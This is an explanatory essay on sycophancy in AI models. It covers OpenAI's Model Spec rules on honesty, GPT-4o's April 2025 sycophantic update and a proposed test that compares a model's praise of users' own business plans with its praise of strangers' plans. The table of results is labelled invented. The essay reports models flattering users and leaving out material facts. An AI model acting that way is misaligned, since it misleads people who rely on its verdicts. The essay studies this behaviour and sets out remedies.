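OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In early 2025 the company wanted them to be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. In the October 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) also said that withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding counted as lying. A model that had read the shop owner's lease and praised her plan without mentioning that the lease forbids repair work would have broken this rule, even if all its praise was true. However, the rule was a default that users and the companies building on the model could override with explicit instructions.

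The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how it was reorganised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. That value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

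*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need help, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. The model should consider how the person might respond to relevant facts and overlooked consequences, and raise these when appropriate. For the shop owner, this would mean pointing out the problem with the lease and leaving her to decide whether to negotiate, move or give up. Such criticism is less likely to end a good project than simply saying that the plan will not work.

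Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in a constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasising character and virtue. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles, by contrast, as rules of action. A specific rule is easier to check, since a tester can look at whether a reply left out a material fact, for example. Good character might carry over better to cases the rules don't cover, but a tester would still have to judge it by the model's replies.

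A model can break rules that its developer has published. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which broke OpenAI's existing rule against sycophancy. OpenAI had also adopted the "sounding board" aim before it released GPT-5.4-mini, the model that gave better feedback to people who claimed to have written the work.

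### A test of praise and criticism

A direct test would measure how a model treats good and weak work, and then how people respond to its verdicts. Researchers could take old business plans that the model has not seen, 100 that succeeded and 100 that failed. They would submit each plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask the model whether the owner should go ahead. They would count a yes as praise, so they would not need to interpret polite language. The table shows invented results.

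| Plan presented as | Praise for good plans | Praise for weak plans | Effect of praise on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | 92% | 70% | × 1.3 |
| A stranger's | 85% | 40% | × 2.1 |

The last column divides the first praise rate by the second, which gives the factor by which praise should multiply the odds that a plan is good, whatever the user believed beforehand. This model identifies many weak plans when they belong to a stranger, but praises 30 percentage points more of them when they belong to the user. Sycophancy causes this difference, not ignorance, so better training about business would not remove it.

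In the second half of the test, people would judge their own plans. They would estimate their chance of success, read the model's verdict and estimate again. Suppose a typical owner starts at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and rises to 60% after praise. She has multiplied her odds by 2.25, but the praise justified a factor of only 1.3, which would have taken her to about 47%, so she gave it too much weight. Criticism should change her estimate much more, because this model criticizes only 8% of users' own plans that are good and 30% of those that are weak. It should lower her estimate from 40% to about 15%. If she drops only to 30%, she has given the criticism too little weight.

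Telling some of the owners that the same verdicts came from a fellow founder would show how much of any overreaction comes from perceived machine expertise.

In the first half of the test, luck makes a model look less discerning than it is, because some sound plans fail and some poor ones succeed. With 100 plans in each group, a praise rate of 70% is also uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The comparison between "mine" and "a stranger's" should be more precise because it uses the same plans twice.

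Researchers have already carried out parts of this test. In their feedback comparison, Naveed and Fain varied who had written the work but did not report whether the model's praise distinguished good work from weak work. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models approved of conduct that other people had condemned, and how that approval affected readers. A study that combined these parts would show whether people give a model's verdicts on their own ideas more weight than the model's accuracy justifies.

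### Reasons, comparisons and limits

One partly tested remedy is to instruct the model to be objective. When Naveed and Fain did this, sycophancy fell on most of their measures but did not disappear, and users liked the model less. Other remedies would change what the model's verdict contains.

Giving specific reasons is the approach with the most evidence behind it, though that evidence is mixed. Trainee teachers made more corrections after comments that raters had scored highly, partly for being specific, and step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists. But long explanations and plausible citations can also make wrong answers more convincing. Reasons seem to help most when the reader can check them. A shop owner, for example, can check whether her rent comes to a third of her forecast sales, but she can't check a comment that her concept is compelling.

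A model could also compare her plan with similar ones. If it ranks 20 plans and calls only the best two excellent, it can't praise most of them. It should rank them without being told which is hers, since it may otherwise rank hers higher. It should also choose the other plans without regard to her hopes. The puzzle experiment supports this only indirectly. Random examples helped people far more than the ones GPT-5.1 normally gave, but participants were looking for a rule and had no work of their own to compare.

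Researchers have mostly used questions with known answers to test what happens when a model states the limits of its competence. On medical questions, for example, people were more accurate when the model expressed doubt in the first person. General warnings about sycophancy did little to reduce a chatbot's influence. A limit attached to a particular claim may work better than a general warning because people know what to check, although they may then check the rest less carefully. A model could tell the shop owner that her arithmetic is correct, that it doesn't know how many people in her town cycle, and that she would learn more about demand from running a trial stall for a month than from its opinion.
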